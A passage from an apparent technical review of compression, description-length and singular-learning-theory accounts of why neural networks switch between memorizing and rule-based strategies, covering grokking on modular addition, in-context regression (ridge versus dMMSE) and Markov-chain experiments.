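Elmoznino and colleagues also compared the transformers with small networks trained from scratch by gradient descent on each dataset. The transformers did better with few examples, but with many examples the small networks caught up, and on Mastermind they overtook the transformers. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that this is because a transformer has only one pass over its context and limited room to store what it infers, whereas gradient descent can run for as long as needed. GPT-4 did worse on Mastermind than a baseline that predicted labels only from how often each had appeared in the context. Training on next-item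 prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a short code on unfamiliar tasks.

A complete description must also include the learner itself, and the length of that part affects the choice between ridge and dMMSE. dMMSE memorizes the whole set of T tasks, although Elmoznino and colleagues argue that training on many tasks prevents a learner from memorizing any one of them. The lower training loss of dMMSE also gives it a shorter prequential code. Ridge can have the shorter total description only if the ridge learner itself takes fewer bits to describe, and the prediction loss doesn't count those bits.

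## Compression accounts of the switch from memorizing to a rule

In grokking, a network first memorizes the answers to its training examples and much later learns a rule that also works on unseen ones. Several researchers explain this switch as compression. A table of stored answers gets longer with every training example, while a rule stays the same length, so with enough examples the rule is the shorter description.

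### The cost of a lookup table

The standard example is addition modulo 113. The input is two whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs. Stating one of 113 equally likely answers takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so a table of the answers to 30% of the pairs takes about 26,000 bits. The rule's description stays the same length however many examples it covers. Suppose that length is 5,000 bits. The rule would then be shorter than the table beyond about 730 examples, which is less than 6% of the pairs.

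DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, point out that a lookup table of memorized labels achieves no compression, because it takes as many bits as the labels themselves. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, accordingly places pure memorization at the zero point of a scale of understanding. Guessing uniformly among the 113 possible answers also takes 6.8 bits per label, so a table never has a shorter total description than guessing. A learner that minimized description length would guess below 730 examples, use the rule above that, and never have a reason to memorize.

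The argument holds only if the set of possible inputs is large enough. With modulus 5, the complete table has 25 answers and takes 58 bits to store, which is probably fewer than any description of the rule inside a network would take.

### Why the delay needs a separate explanation

When a network trains on 30% of the pairs, the rule's description is about 21,000 bits shorter than the memorized table's throughout training. Both fit the training data perfectly, so a Bayesian learner would prefer the rule from the start. The calculation can explain which strategy the network ends up with, but not why it uses the table for many thousands of steps first.

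Explaining the delay before the switch requires at least two more assumptions. Gradient descent must learn the lookup table faster than the rule, or the network would not memorize first. Something must also keep changing the network after the training loss has almost reached zero, when the gradient of the loss is small. Weight decay can do this because it shrinks the weights at every step.

The lower-order terms of the free energy could also delay the switch, but only if further passes through the same data acted like additional data.

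### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute grokking to weight decay and the slow learning of a generalizing circuit. A *circuit* here is an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, the scores from which a network calculates its probabilities. A larger logit for the correct answer lowers the loss. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Weight decay penalizes large norms, so training gradually shifts norm from less efficient circuits to more efficient ones. In this account, grokking occurs if a generalizing circuit exists, is more efficient than the memorizing one, and takes longer to learn.

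To check that these conditions are sufficient, Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which two fixed tables stand in for the circuits. Both tables give the right answers on the training data, but only one also does on the test data, and training adjusts the strength of each. When the generalizing table had half the norm of the other and a much slower start, the simulation reproduced grokking. When it had twice the norm, the test loss never fell. With equal learning speeds, the test loss fell together with the training loss. Varma and colleagues set the speeds and efficiencies by hand, so the simulation doesn't explain where the differences come from.

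They explain the efficiency with a version of the lookup-table argument. Each new training example forces the memorizing circuit to store more, so it needs a larger norm to produce the same logits, while the generalizing circuit already handles the new example. There should therefore be a *critical dataset size* at which the two are equally efficient. To test this, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels served as pure memorizers. The generalizers were networks that had been trained on large datasets and got over 95% of their logits' size from the trigonometric functions used by the known addition algorithm. As the dataset grew, the norm needed for a given logit increased in the memorizers and stayed the same in the generalizers. The results varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizers were more efficient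 than the generalizers.

The theory also made a new prediction. If a network has learned the rule and then continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, it should go back to memorizing, which Varma and colleagues call *ungrokking*. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the networks generalized perfectly, then continued with only a subset. Final test accuracy fell sharply from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the subset shrank. As Varma and colleagues had also predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect where this drop happened. When both circuits fit the data, stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both, so it doesn't change which one has the smaller penalty. Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for the account, because slow learning can't explain why networks that had already learned the rule stopped using it.

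Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits might share the norm and produce middling test accuracy, though the theory does not require this. Varma and colleagues ran ten seeds at each of twenty dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least 6 of the 200 runs ended with middling test accuracy. Other runs paused at intermediate accuracy before generalizing fully. In one, with 1,532 examples, test accuracy stayed around 55% for ten million passes through the data before rising to 100%.

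However, the critical size varies with the network's starting point. Networks that started with the rule ended at about 70% accuracy with 800–1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 for the same accuracy. A posterior over two strategies would not depend on the starting point. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplified concept, because initialization and training affect which circuits a network finds. The 800–1,000 range is close to the 730 in the bit calculation only by coincidence, since the 5,000 bits were an assumption.

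### How long the delay lasts

If grokking waits for the weights to shrink, the delay should depend on how fast they shrink. Suppose that the squared norm falls exponentially at rate r, from V₁ when the network has memorized to the value V₂ at which it generalizes. The delay is then

$$t=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{V_1}{V_2}.$$

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes a law for the delay between memorizing the training data and learning the rule. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derives a delay proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) for linear models, where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and β the momentum. Momentum carries part of each update over to the next. Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the delay. Kim found the same scaling in modular addition.

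*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports the most demanding test. Its formula, calibrated on one training configuration, predicted the delays in 26 runs with other settings with an average error of 17.7%, although the delays varied 41-fold. Repeated runs of one configuration differ by about 20%, so this is as accurate as one could expect. Freezing the weight norm or the weight decay prevented grokking in all six runs, while all three unmodified runs grokked.

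These results are good evidence that weight decay caused the switch in those networks, but it can't be the only possible cause, because Power and colleagues had already seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent itself has a weaker bias towards efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which the delay persists without weight decay, and regularization changes how long it lasts and whether the network reaches a given test performance.

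Learning speed also matters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses measured times for memorizing and generalizing to predict where grokking occurs. The predicted limit was a modulus of about 168, but grokking also occurred in five cases at 173, 181 and 191.

### Complexity measured while networks grok

If grokking is compression, a network's complexity should fall after it has memorized the training data, while its training accuracy stays constant. Three groups measured complexity in different ways.

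In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) estimate how many different linear functions a network combines. For every pair of inputs, they measure how close to linear the network's output is along the straight line between them. The eigenvalues of the resulting similarity matrix give the *linear mapping number*, an estimate of the number of groups of inputs that share one linear function. The researchers trained small fully connected networks on addition modulo 31, on combining permutations of four objects, and on digit-by-digit XOR of two five-digit binary numbers. In all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily between memorization and generalization, roughly in line with the test loss. In modular addition, this period lasted from about step 200 to step 7,600.

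On the XOR task, the number rose again after generalization, from about 15 to 20, and then fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network was switching between two versions of the rule. One treats all four combinations of two binary digits separately, which gives 20 cases for five pairs of digits. The other treats (0,1) and (1,0) alike, which gives 15. They didn't check this by examining the network's internals. The result also depends on which layer is measured, since the decline between memorization and generalization appeared only in the first hidden layer.

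DeMoss and colleagues measure a network's complexity by the compressed size of its weights. Compressing the raw weights with the standard program bzip2 gave nearly constant file sizes throughout training, because most of the file was random detail left over from initialization. They therefore round the weights and replace the matrices with simpler approximations before compressing, keeping the change in loss below a set amount. They trained transformers on four operations modulo 113, using 20% of the pairs for addition and multiplication and 30% for subtraction and division. With regularization, complexity rose as the networks memorized and fell as they generalized. Without it, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalized.

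The permitted change in loss was 1 in most of these measurements. If that is one nat per example, the simplified network could need up to 3,700 additional bits to specify the 2,554 labels of the addition task, so the file size alone is not the full description length. DeMoss and colleagues also calculated the total, which was lowest for networks trained with their own regularizer. This regularizer adds noise to the weights and penalizes matrices that resist simplification. Even these networks were too large for the theoretical guarantee on test error to be informative. With 2,554 examples, the description would have to be shorter than about 5,100 bits.

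Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence*, found a similar fall in complexity in a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They replaced each weight with one of four levels according to its rank within its layer, so that a general shrinking of the weights could not affect the result. They then cut the matrices into four-by-four blocks and added up the estimated length of the shortest program that could produce each distinct block. This total stayed high until step 1,000, dropped sharply by step 10,000, and was lowest at step 100,000. By then, bypassing the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 barely reduced accuracy.

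Complexity falls on all three measures, but none of them shows that this fall causes generalization. Weight decay could cause both. The runs by DeMoss and colleagues are consistent with this, because the same networks stayed complex without regularization even though a shorter solution existed.

### Grokking in singular learning theory

The free-energy account gives a similar prediction, with complexity measured by the local learning coefficient (LLC). If a lookup table and a rule have equal training loss, the network should end up using the one with the lower LLC.

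Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, separate this preference from the timing of the switch, which they attribute to the optimizer. They don't treat training time as a sample size. They trained two-layer networks with quadratic activations on addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 seeds, the local learning coefficient (LLC), estimated from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell while training accuracy stayed the same and validation accuracy rose.

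Cullen and colleagues' formulas give weaker support than their measurements for the idea that the rule is simpler than memorization. For a modulus p and K hidden units, they put the local learning coefficient (LLC) of the memorizing solution between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, and that of a typical generalizing solution at K(3p − 1)/2. In the main experiment, with p = 53 and K = 1,024, this gives between 2,800 and 27,000 for memorization and 81,000 for the rule, the opposite of the predicted order. The two formulas are not directly comparable, because the memorizing one holds the hidden weights fixed and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may use fewer distinct units than it has. The rule would need to use fewer than about 340 of the 1,024 units to fall below the upper value for memorization. But they found that the final LLC grows in proportion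 to the width, which suggests that wider networks do use more units. The case for a simpler rule therefore rests on the measured LLC curves, and those estimates are less reliable while the network's weights are still changing.

The 2025 study *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tested whether the free energy also predicts the delay before grokking. Anish Lakkapragada borrowed the Arrhenius law from chemistry, in which the time a reaction takes depends exponentially on an energy difference. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53 and, for the 168 that grokked, compared the delay with the change in free energy. The relation was weak. He counted its downward slope as support, though his formula gives an upward slope if its temperature factor is positive. The chemical law also uses the height of the barrier between two states,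 which he did not measure. In a separate test on a wave-shaped function, a wide network that memorized had a lower LLC than a model built from the right wave functions, which is another reason not to assume that the rule always has the lower LLC.

### Why in-context learning switches the other way

In the regression problem, networks move from the general rule, ridge, to the memorizing predictor, dMMSE. Carroll and colleagues describe grokking as a transition in the opposite direction. Both directions follow from the same trade-off, because the memorized tables in the two cases grow differently and affect the training loss differently.

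In grokking, the table and the rule have the same loss on the training data, and the table needs a new entry for each example. In regression, the table holds T task vectors, however many sequences arrive, and it lowers the loss on each of them by ΔL. If K_rule is the length of the rule and K_table that of the T stored tasks, the log odds of memorizing in bits are

$$\text{grokking: } K_{\text{rule}}-n\log_2 p, \qquad\qquad \text{regression: } n\,\Delta L-(K_{\text{table}}-K_{\text{rule}}).$$

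More data lowers the first expression and raises the second. Suppose T = 64 and each of the 512 stored numbers takes 10 bits. The table then takes 5,120 bits regardless of the number of sequences. If it saves 0.1 bits per sequence, the total saving exceeds the table's size after about 51,000 sequences. In modular addition, each entry covers only one question, so the training data never save enough bits to offset storing it. If every regression sequence came from a new task, the regression table would also need a new entry each time, and ridge would give the shorter total description.

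| | Grokking | In-context regression |
|---|---|---|
| What the table stores | One answer per training example | T task vectors |
| Length of the table as data accumulate | Grows | Stays the same |
| Training loss of the table | Same as the rule's | Lower than the rule's |
| Strategy that more data favours | Rule | Table |

The accuracy-complexity trade-off explains strategy switching more completely in regression than in grokking. In regression, it can account for both the early use of ridge and its replacement, although networks switch more slowly than it predicts. In grokking, it accounts only for the final strategy, and explaining the early memorization requires a difference in learning speed.

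Weight decay favours the general strategy in both grokking and the image-labelling experiments. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency also explains why in-context learning persisted under weight decay in the image-labelling experiments. In-context learning is a general strategy, so it should need a smaller weight norm than storing the labels when the dataset is large. In that setting weight decay works against the training loss, whereas in grokking it favours one of two strategies that fit equally well.

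### Tasks that need both a rule and a table

Some tasks require a network to learn a rule and memorize exceptions to it, as with regular and irregular verbs. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study a simple version. Each input is a random vector with a label of +1 or −1. A fixed linear rule determines the labels of a fraction 1 − ε of the examples. The remaining examples are "facts" with random labels, and nothing in the data marks them as such. Farné and colleagues measure the network's error in applying the rule to new inputs and its error in recalling the labels of the facts.

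Memorizing these facts does not shorten the description if each appears only once. If a fraction ε = 0.2 of the labels is random, half of those agree with the rule by chance, so 10% of all labels contradict it. Encoding the labels with a rule that allows for this error rate takes 0.47 bits per label, or about 4,700 bits for 10,000 examples. Listing the exceptions also takes about 4,700 bits, so storing them saves nothing. With ten copies of every example, the rule alone would take 47,000 bits if errors were encoded independently for each copy, while the list would still take 4,700. As in the regression problem, memorizing helps when training uses each stored entry many times.

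In the Rules-and-Facts model, the trade-off between the two errors comes instead from regularization. Farné and colleagues analysed kernel regression and related methods, which learn only how to combine fixed functions. With enough parameters, these methods can learn the rule and fit every fact, but the regularization that minimizes error on the rule can be strong enough to prevent them from recalling every fact. In kernel regression with squared error, many kernels reach the lowest possible error on the rule with tuned regularization, but far fewer do so while also recalling every fact. On a version of the task built from CIFAR-10 images, the conflict remained for fixed kernels. Features learned by deeper networks reduced it substantially, improving performance on the rule while preserving recall.

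Comparing only a pure table with a pure rule leaves out solutions that combine the two. The training problem has a single best solution for the regularized methods that Farné and colleagues analyse, so the model describes the balance that training reaches between memorizing and using a rule, not a switch from one to the other. In this setting, weight decay strong enough to favour the rule can also remove facts that the network needs.

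## Whether different complexity measures rank strategies alike

Transient ridge has a Bayesian explanation only if ridge is the simpler strategy. The studies described so far measured simplicity by the size of a compressed program, the local learning coefficient (LLC), the area under a learning curve and the size of the weights. These measures depend on different things, so they could rank ridge and dMMSE differently.

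### Six measures of ridge and dMMSE

The table covers the regression problem with eight-dimensional tasks. Flatness means how little the loss rises when one perturbs the weights.

| Measure | What it depends on | Can one compute it for an ideal strategy? | Result for ridge and dMMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed program size | Programming language, its libraries, the compressor | Yes | dMMSE's size grows in proportion to T, ridge's is constant |
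| LLC | Architecture and data distribution (estimates also depend on the sampler) | No, only for a trained network | dMMSE is simpler at small T and more complex from about where the detour through ridge begins |
| Prequential code length | Architecture, optimizer, starting weights, order of examples | Only for an exact Bayesian learner | Unknown |
| Weight norm | Architecture, scaling of the weights | Only as the smallest norm that implements it, which is hard to find | Unknown |
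| Parameter count | Architecture | Yes | Equal |
| Flatness | Scaling of the weights, size of the perturbation | No | Unknown |

Compressed program size is the easiest measure to apply to a formula such as ridge regression, but it depends on what the programming language provides. Ridge inverts a matrix, which takes one library call in Python, but a transformer has to build the inversion, or an approximation to it, from attention and feed-forward layers.

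Prequential code length would be hard to obtain for ridge and dMMSE. Marty and colleagues isolated each visual clue by shuffling the others, but ridge and dMMSE use the same input pairs, so shuffling cannot separate them. A network that trains on a moderate number of tasks also learns ridge before dMMSE, so its learning curve reflects learning both.

Rescaling a network's weights can change its weight norm and flatness without changing its predictions. Take the network y = abx with a correct slope of 6. The weights a = 2 and b = 3 have a squared norm of 13, while a = 1 and b = 6 have a squared norm of 37. Adding independent noise of variance 0.01 to each weight raises the expected squared error at x = 1 by 0.13 in the first case and 0.37 in the second. Both settings compute the same function and have a local learning coefficient (LLC) of 1/2. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% of each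 weight would remove the difference in error here, since the expected error would rise by 0.72 in either case.

The LLC is nevertheless related to flatness. Carroll and colleagues point out that their estimator resembles "expected sharpness", the average rise in loss under random perturbations. The estimator draws its perturbations from a distribution that favours low loss, whereas sharpness usually uses noise of a fixed size. The two measures can therefore differ in how they rank basins with the same shape but different widths. For example, fixed noise raises an excess loss of w² a hundred times as much as one of 0.01w², but both have an LLC of 1/2. The difference in width enters the free energy through the bounded terms.

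### A growing table and a level estimate

dMMSE needs T task vectors of eight numbers each. At 32 bits per number, the raw table takes 256T bits, or 8,192 bits at T = 32 and 262,144 at T = 1,024. The estimated LLC of the memorizing networks, however, stops rising above T = 32.

The definition of the LLC does not explain this. Suppose a network stores each of the 8T numbers separately, so that a small change to any of them alters the predictions to first order. Each number then adds at least one half to the LLC, for a total of at least 4T. With n = 153.6 million sequences in these training runs, each half adds ½ log₂ n, or about 13.6 bits, to the penalty. The total is about 3,500 bits at T = 32 and 111,000 bits at T = 1,024. This is less than half the size of the raw table because the data don't determine each number to 32-bit precision, but both grow in proportion to T.

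One possible explanation is that the networks memorize only part of the table. A large omission seems unlikely, because networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to dMMSE. They could still store the vectors less precisely as T grows, but that would only reduce the number of bits per task. Storing independent Gaussian numbers with a mean squared error of 0.01 takes at least 3.3 bits each, or about 850 bits for 32 tasks and 3,400 for 128. No code can avoid this growth at a fixed precision, because the task vectors are random and share no pattern.

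The sampler is a likelier cause. A stored vector affects only the 1/T of sequences that come from its task, so moving it by δ raises the average loss by about |δ|²/T, if the context usually identifies the task. At nβ = 30, the sampler gives this change a weight of exp(−30|δ|²/T), so each stored number varies around its trained value with a variance of about T/60. That is 0.5 at T = 32 and 2.1 at T = 128. The original numbers have a variance of 1, so at T = 128 the sampler can scramble the table completely. Extra entries can then add little to the estimate.

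This calculation is rough, because a transformer may not store its tasks as separate numbers and the sampling chains may be too short to move that far, but it does suggest a test. If the sampler causes the plateau, a larger nβ should move it to a higher T. If the networks store only some of the tasks, the plateau should stay in place and the networks' losses on individual training tasks should fall into two groups.

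### Effects on the order and the crossover

At T = 1, dMMSE only has to multiply x by one fixed vector, whereas ridge must still estimate a vector from the context. A sensible measure should rank dMMSE as simpler at T = 1 and ridge as simpler at T = 1,024. Measures can differ on where the order reverses, which determines the smallest T at which ridge should appear first. Parameter count never reverses the order because it gives both strategies the same penalty. Since dMMSE has the lower loss, a Bayesian learner using parameter count would use dMMSE from the start at every T.

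The size of the complexity gap determines when the table replaces ridge. With T = 32 and, for illustration, a loss gap of 0.05 nats per sequence and zero complexity for ridge, the raw table's complexity of 5,678 nats puts the crossover at about 114,000 sequences. An LLC of 128 puts it at about 26,000. Both measures rank the strategies in the same order, but their crossover points differ by a factor of more than four.

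Wurgaft and colleagues' fitted model is just as sensitive to how complexity grows with T. In the earlier example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, its complexity gap rises from 10.5 nats at T = 32 to 27 nats at T = 128. If the true gap stayed level over this range, as the LLC estimates do, the switch at T = 128 would come about 6.5 times sooner than the model predicts. Both calculations use the same loss gap, so accurate measurements of switching times could help decide which complexity curve is right.

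### Whether the fitted exponent hides a wrong measure

If the compressed size K correctly measured a strategy's complexity for a transformer, the penalty K^β would fit with β = 1, but the ablations rule out that value.

β cannot repair a wrong ranking, as the classification maps showed. But it can hide an error in the size of the gap or in its growth with T, and a single number has to correct both. In the earlier example it shrinks the gap at T = 64 from about 11,000 nats to 17, and it also slows the growth of the gap. Between T = 64 and T = 256, the difference in compressed size grows fourfold, while the gap after applying β grows from 17 to only 40 nats.

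If compressed size measured complexity correctly except for its units, one could instead divide it by about 640. The gap would again be 17 nats at T = 64 but would reach 69 at T = 256. Like the power, this factor is a single free parameter, so the two forms could be compared fairly. If the factor fitted as well as the power, the data would not support any particular growth of complexity with T.

Network width is another reason for suspicion, because Wurgaft and colleagues found that β falls as the feed-forward layers get wider, yet the program for dMMSE is the same at every width. So β must at least partly measure a property of the network. They call the simple relation between program length and implementation cost a crucial limitation, and suggest improving it with architecture-dependent measures of effective parameters, such as the LLC. But the LLC could not simply replace K in their formula,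 because its penalty grows with ln n and because nobody can measure it for dMMSE at a T where no network has reached dMMSE.

### A description length for singular models

The two-part code of classical description length theory works for regular models, in which each parameter needs a precision of about 1/√n. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extends it to singular models such as neural networks.

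In this two-part code, the sender and receiver share an architecture and agree on a finite set of reference distributions. Every distribution the network can represent lies within a small KL divergence ε of one of them. The sender names the reference distribution closest to the best fit, then uses it to encode the data. The length of the name is minus the logarithm of the share of parameter space that lies within ε of that distribution, so a distribution that many weight settings implement gets a short name.

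The best tolerance is proportional to 1/n, which corresponds to a precision of 1/√n in a regular model. The name then takes about λ ln n nats. The total is longer than a code that uses the true distribution by λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n, the complexity terms of Watanabe's free energy formula, plus a bounded amount. The LLC penalty is thus the length of an actual message, and description length and free energy have the same leading terms for this code. The theorem assumes independent examples from a distribution that the network can represent exactly. In this code the architecture replaces the programming language, so the result does not relate the LLC to the length of a Python program.

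Urdshals and colleagues then compared the LLC with a practical form of compression in Pythia, a family of public language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. More complex networks should need more values, and the number did rise with the estimated LLC. The relation was close to linear over a large part of training, with an R² of at least 0.98.

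This agreement is a useful independent check on the LLC estimates because rounding needs no sampler. But the R² comes from fits that leave out some checkpoints, and both quantities rise with training time in most of the models. Two unrelated quantities would also be highly correlated if both increased smoothly during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plots against the training step look much like the plots against the LLC.

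Other forms of compression agreed less closely:

- When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less compression, but the relation flattened late in training for the largest model.
- Noise in proportion to each weight mostly gave the expected trend. Noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated picture, probably because the weights change in magnitude during training. This is the scaling problem of the network y = abx.
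- Removing attention heads at random produced curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

The theory behind the rounding experiment gives far too few bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues argue that a grid cell should have no more volume than the low-loss region, so a model with d weights needs (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, where λ is the LLC. Their LLC estimates are in the hundreds. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with λ = 500 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight, although even a grid of two values takes one bit.

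A grid cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the low-loss region. Suppose the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect. The low-loss region is then a long strip of width 2√ε. An evenly spaced grid needs a spacing of about √ε in both directions, which takes ½ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, twice what the formula gives, and the bits for w₂ are wasted. In a large network nearly all directions may be flat, so uniform rounding can waste almost all its bits. Under the formula, the logarithm of the number of values is also proportional to the LLC, while the reported fits are for the number itself. Over a narrow range, the two relationships are hard to tell apart.

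Urdshals and colleagues regard the absolute LLC values as unrealistic for models of this size and compare only checkpoints of a single model under the same sampler settings. They also cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that the temperature β, which scales the loss in the sampler, sets the resolution at which the sampler measures the loss surface. This fits the explanation above that the plateau occurs because the sampler cannot resolve a large table.

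Rounding would be a good test for ridge and dMMSE. One could apply it to the regression networks of Carroll and colleagues, which all trained for the same number of steps, so training time could not create the correlation. If the required precision kept rising above T = 32, the LLC plateau would more likely be an estimation error. If the required precision also levelled off, that would favour the view that the networks store the tasks less precisely.

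### Universal codes for transformers

The *invariance theorem* of algorithmic information theory states that changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant that does not depend on what the program computes. Complexity measures tied to one network lack this guarantee. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) ask in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* whether a description length for a transformer's weights could have a similar guarantee.

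Shaw and colleagues call a two-part code *universal* if its shortest total length for any dataset is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. No finite transformer can provide a universal code, because it cannot run every program. They therefore prove a weaker result for a family of transformer encoders, which are transformers that can use the whole input at every position. As the number of layers and the context window grow, the shortest total length approaches that of a universal code, up to a constant.

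The proof builds a transformer that simulates a general-purpose computer. Extra vectors at the start of the input contain a program, and the attention and feed-forward weights act as its interpreter. The prior assigns probability 2^(−|z|) to the weights for a program of |z| bits and zero to every other setting, so the description length of these weights equals the length of the program.

The constant limits what this means for ridge and dMMSE. If changing from one universal code to another can shift the difference in complexity between the two strategies by 5,000 bits, the codes can rank them differently at T = 4, where the raw table takes only 1,024 bits. At T = 1,024, the table takes 262,144 bits, so both codes would give the same ranking. Universality is therefore least useful for comparing the strategies at small T, where their order reverses.

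Exact program length also has the same problem at large T as it does with the watermark banks. If a pseudorandom generator produced the task vectors, the Kolmogorov complexity of dMMSE would hardly grow with T. Neither a standard compressor nor a network can find the seed, so the compressor's crude estimate of program length is more relevant to learning here than the exact quantity.

Shaw and colleagues also construct a description length that gradient descent can minimize directly. On an algorithmic task, this objective favoured a hand-built solution that was highly compressible and generalized well, but standard optimizers did not find such a solution from random starting weights. A complexity measure can therefore rank the simple strategy first and still fail to predict what a network learns.

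### Whether networks have a simplicity prior

Both the fitted model and the free-energy account need some form of prior preference for simple strategies. Wurgaft et al. treat this preference as a well-known property of neural networks, and Marty et al. call it well documented, citing Valle-Pérez et al. (2018) and Mingard et al. (2025), among others.

The argument for such a prior is that randomly drawn weights produce some functions far more often than others, because many more weight settings give those functions. For example, suppose a single unit outputs "true" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive, where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Only two of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs always give the same answer, but the random unit computes one of these two with a probability of 55%.

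The same calculation also shows why this preference is not a general preference for short programs. The function that is true only when both inputs are 1 has a probability of 1.5%, while the function that is true only when both are 0 has a probability of 4.2%, although the two are equally complicated. They would be equally likely if the inputs took the values −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. The function that is true when exactly one input is 1 also has a short description, but its probability is zero because a single unit cannot compute it.

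The claim that networks are biased towards simple functions is true by definition if one measures simplicity by weight volume, as in the code of Urdshals and colleagues, because random weights are more likely to produce functions with more volume. The claim is informative only when volume agrees with an independent measure of simplicity, such as program length. Shaw and colleagues constructed a transformer with a prior that favours shorter programs, but they assigned that prior by hand, and ordinary random weights do not contain an interpreter for programs.

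Results for random networks are also hard to extend to ridge and dMMSE. If implementing ridge takes 4,000 bits, random weights would produce it with a probability of about 2^(−4,000), far too low for any sampling experiment to find it. A preference for constant functions over irregular ones doesn't establish the relative probability of two elaborate strategies that random weights almost never produce. Comparing them requires measurements around networks that have already learned them, which the LLC provides. The crossing of the LLC estimates near the start of the detour is therefore more relevant to transient ridge than evidence about random networks, despite the doubts about the estimator at larger T.

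## Evidence from Markov chains, language models and diffusion models

In the regression problem, researchers can write down the two main strategies before training begins, and in the Markov chain experiments they have four candidates. This is rarely possible elsewhere. For diffusion models, which generate images, they can write down only the memorizing strategy, and for language models they have no list of candidate strategies.

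### Four strategies on Markov chains

Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 symbols. Each sequence came from one of T Markov chains with ten possible symbols. T ranged from 4 to 2,048. The table lists the four algorithms whose weighted average described the networks.

| | Counts single symbols | Counts transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Consults the T stored chains | Unigram retrieval | Bigram retrieval |
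| Uses the context alone | Unigram inference | Bigram inference |

For this task, bigram retrieval is the memorizing predictor and bigram inference is the generalizing one. At T = 64, the network first used unigram inference, switched to bigram inference at around step 600 and began shifting slowly towards bigram retrieval after about step 1,000. Bigram retrieval was dominant and stable with four chains, but did not noticeably appear within 108,000 steps with 2,048 chains.

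Ranking the strategies by loss and complexity predicts their order at T = 64. Unigram inference ignores the current symbol and loses about 170 nats per sequence compared with a predictor that knows the true chain. Bigram inference has to learn 90 free probabilities from each context and, by a rough estimate, loses 70 nats. Bigram retrieval only has to identify which stored chain generated the sequence, so it loses at most ln T, or about 4 nats. The loss therefore falls at each switch, while the strategy's description gets longer, from counting symbols to counting pairs to storing a table.

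The effect of T, the number of chains, also fits the trade-off. Neither inference strategy stores chains, so the switch between them should come at the same time regardless of T. Park and colleagues found that bigram inference emerged at nearly the same step for values of T up to 32 times apart. The table for bigram retrieval grows with T, and that strategy was harder to reach with more chains. The change in the loss gap matters little here, because the gap shrinks only from about 66 nats at T = 64 to 62 at T = 2,048. In regression, however, both the loss gap and the complexity gap change with T.

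The networks switched to retrieval much later than a Bayesian learner would. At 10 bits per probability, 64 chains take about 40,000 nats to store, so a Bayesian learner would switch after about 600 sequences, or about five training steps of 128 sequences each. The networks took about a thousand steps.

Some networks also used the strategies in an order that should not occur if complexity is measured by program length. At intermediate T, a network could start with retrieval, move to inference and later return to retrieval. When the network had to learn its own representation of positions in the sequence, unigram retrieval came before bigram inference at T = 128. A program for unigram retrieval is longer than one for bigram inference because it contains the whole table of chains, which bigram inference does not need. If each strategy's complexity is fixed, more data can only favour longer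 programs, so a network should not switch from unigram retrieval to bigram inference.

Park and colleagues explain the order by the wiring each algorithm needs. Counting symbols only requires averaging over the context, while counting transitions requires attention heads that work together across layers. They argue for this ranking without measuring it, but one experiment supports it. They changed the tokens, the units the transformer reads, so that each encoded the latest transition as well as the current symbol. The network could then count transitions without those heads, and the unigram retrieval phase disappeared. The change made bigram retrieval easier to implement without altering the lowest loss it can reach, so the experiment is close to a direct test of the trade-off. However, the change probably also made bigram retrieval faster to learn, and the experiment cannot separate the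 two effects.

Other changes to the network suggest that it stores the training chains in its feed-forward layers. Bigram inference appeared with only 32 chains when these layers were one-sixteenth as wide, and no longer appeared with 64 when they were four times as wide. Changing the number of attention heads made little difference. Park and colleagues could also reconstruct the transition probabilities of training chains from individual feed-forward units when the network used bigram retrieval, but not when it used bigram inference.

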